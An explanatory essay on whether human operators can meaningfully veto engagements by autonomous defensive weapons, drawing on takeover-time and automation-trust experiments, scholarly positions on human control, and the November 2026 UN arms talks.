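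A supervisor needs more time to judge whether to intervene than to press a button. In the illustrative log-normal distribution of drivers' takeover times, 59 percent of responses take longer than 2.4 seconds and 1 percent take longer than 7.9. These are times for a first action in traffic. In the studies that Cardosi and colleagues cite, pilots needed 8 to 11 seconds to respond to urgent alerts. A supervisor with 7.9 seconds can almost always press a button in time, but often cannot first determine whether they should. With 37 seconds and a single object to assess, a useful check is at least possible.

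### The cost of a wrong veto

A careful supervisor can still do harm by stopping a correct engagement. Suppose a weapon selects 1,000 targets, 2 of them wrongly, and its supervisor stops 90 percent of the wrong engagements and 2 percent of the correct ones. The supervisor prevents about 2 mistakes and lets about 20 real attacks through. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, perhaps because the weapon is near a busy air route, the same supervisor prevents 90 mistakes and lets 18 attacks through. A veto is therefore far more useful when the weapon often makes mistakes, and a crew that wants to survive will learn not to use it when mistakes are rare.

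The same reasoning applies to the weapon's default, which can be to fire unless someone objects or to hold fire unless someone consents. Neither is safe in the way that a car's minimal risk maneuver is meant to be. If a wrong shot would kill 150 people in an airliner, an attack that gets through would kill 10 sailors, and the interceptor never misses, firing by default kills fewer people on average only when the chance of a wrong target is below 10/160, or about 6 percent. The laws of war do not let a commander simply trade passengers for sailors, but the calculation shows why one default cannot suit both an empty ocean and the approach to an airport, where a wrong target is more likely.

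Institutions also influence which error people fear more. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The order covers approvals, not an operator's veto during an attack. Still, some operators will probably hesitate to cause a delay if they know their commanders have to account for every one.

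### Where weapon crews differ from drivers

The takeover evidence is too pessimistic for weapon crews in several ways. A crew on duty is trained for the task and not occupied with another one, so it should respond much faster than distracted participants in simulators, as professional test drivers do on public roads. A veto also needs no takeover buffer, since nobody has to steer afterwards. And the crew can learn what is in the area long before an attack. A supervisor who already knows that a friendly aircraft is returning from the north can veto an engagement in that direction almost by reflex, much as airline pilots responded faster to a stall they expected.

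In other ways the evidence is too optimistic. A crashed car ahead is obviously a hazard, but a misidentified aircraft can look exactly like a correct target on the display. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an incoming missile. Unlike road hazards, adversaries may also use deception. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. In a letter about its revision, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. If a supervisor depends on the same sensors as the machine, the same deception may fool both.

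Vigilance declines during long watches with no attack, which makes supervision even harder. Crews also get little feedback. A crew may learn only hours later, if ever, that it fired at the wrong aircraft, whereas a driver who fails to brake finds out immediately.

### Experiments with simulated weapons

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested how imperfect advice affects targeting decisions. In their simulation, 18 people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the automation only organized the relevant information, while three others recommended decisions in varying detail. The automation was right 60 percent of the time in one condition and 80 percent in the other.

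People were faster with correct automated advice than by hand. When the more reliable automation was wrong, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended a decision than if it had only organized information. With the less reliable automation, both kinds of error reduced accuracy. Rovira and her colleagues advised that designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations should instead give people information they can inspect. For a weapon, that would mean showing the object's height, speed and transponder signal, not just the label "missile". Reading these takes time, so this approach suits the 37-second case much better than the 8-second one.

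Professional experience does not seem to remove the problem. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, tested air traffic controllers, who detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. They also showed a marginal trend toward worse performance when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms. This evidence is clearer than Metzger and Parasuraman's inconclusive result with controllers. However, controllers usually have minutes to deal with a conflict, so neither experiment shows what happens when they have seconds.

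In a 2007 experiment on workload, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse on three measures and had lower situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain proposed that performance deteriorates once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. If that rule also holds for short bursts of work, a supervisor with 37 seconds should spend no more than 26 of them checking objects. That is enough time to check five objects at 5 seconds each, but a saturation attack may involve many more.

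In an earlier simulation, Cummings reported in 2004, many participants fixated on instant messages even though their primary task was retargeting missiles, and both their performance and their awareness suffered. Messages are part of the job in a real command post, so a designer cannot assume that an operator is watching the right screen.

Newer experiments deal more with trust than with speed. Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission, then had a robot give its opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decisions in most of those cases and did worse as a result. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice,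 and those with a little more tended to trust it too much, an effect that leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore lead weapon crews to trust an AI system before they can judge when it is wrong. But most participants in these experiments were civilians with nothing at stake, and they chose or revised answers rather than stopping a machine.

A direct test would have crews supervise a simulated weapon through watches of normal length. The experimenter would insert rare misidentifications with no special alert, then count how many wrong engagements the crews stopped and how many correct ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that crews stop at least 95 percent of wrong engagements, the experimenter would need 59 crews to face one wrong engagement each, and all 59 would have to stop it. Militaries may have run such tests in secret, but without published results,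 outsiders cannot tell whether the human veto on a given weapon works.

### Real control, nominal control and control in advance

In a 2016 book chapter, the roboticist Noel Sharkey ranked five kinds of supervision, from a person who deliberates about a target before any attack down to a machine that attacks with no human involvement. He ranked second-lowest a machine that selects the target and gives a person limited time to veto. He considered this unacceptable because people under time pressure fall back on fast, automatic reasoning and tend to accept the machine's choice. The experiments on imperfect advice support his claim that people tend to accept it. His objection about time pressure is decisive when the person has only a few seconds, but weaker when the crew has half a minute and already knows the area.

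Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts went further in a 2021 study of air defense systems. They argued that decades of added automation have left operators with only nominal control over specific targeting decisions. Operators need to understand how the system works, grasp the current situation and be able to question the machine's choice, but Bode and Watts concluded that they often cannot do all three. They also worried that militaries have quietly normalized this minimal role, which could make it the standard for other weapons. Their evidence, mainly from documents and accidents, shows convincingly that control can fail in these ways, but studying accidents cannot show how often crews vetoed a wrong engagement.

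John Hawley, a psychologist who worked for the US Army on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns, agreed that putting a person at the console does not guarantee control. He argued that crews needed expertise, built through varied, realistic practice and years in the job. He criticized the Army for assuming that automation reduced the skill they needed and for drilling them in routine procedures. Takeover research partly supports him, because both drivers and pilots respond faster with practice. Training should therefore help with noticing, choosing and acting, but it helps much less with understanding if the display gives even an expert no sign that the target is wrong.

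A fourth position places human control before the engagement. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a human in the "loop" implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. It argues that people exercise judgment when they authorize force, before deploying a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use, but combines them with effective supervision and the ability to intervene in time. The 2023 directive is similar in part, as it requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further input.

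Limits of this kind can do more than a hurried veto. A commander who confines a weapon to a stretch of sea with no civilian air route may turn the case with 100 wrong targets in 1,000 into the one with 2, without anybody having to react in seconds. But conditions change after activation. If an airliner diverts or a friendly patrol returns early, somebody has to notice and switch the weapon off. Supervisors then have minutes instead of seconds, and they have to judge whether the commander's assumptions still hold, which they may well do better than the machine. This seems a more realistic job for them than judging each target.

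This does not answer every objection to such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Someone who believes that a person must judge each use of force will not accept a limit that a commander set hours earlier, even if few mistakes follow. Takeover experiments cannot settle that dispute and can only show that having a few seconds to veto an attack is unlikely to allow the judgment such a critic wants.

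### The UN talks in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Supporters of a treaty hoped that a conference in November 2026 would agree to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it did not, because of opposition from the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the failure to Russia, which blocked formal negotiations, and reports that 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

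CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down and reports that it left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. For now, each military that fields a defensive weapon with a human veto decides for itself how many seconds the supervisor gets and how much evidence it needs that this is enough.
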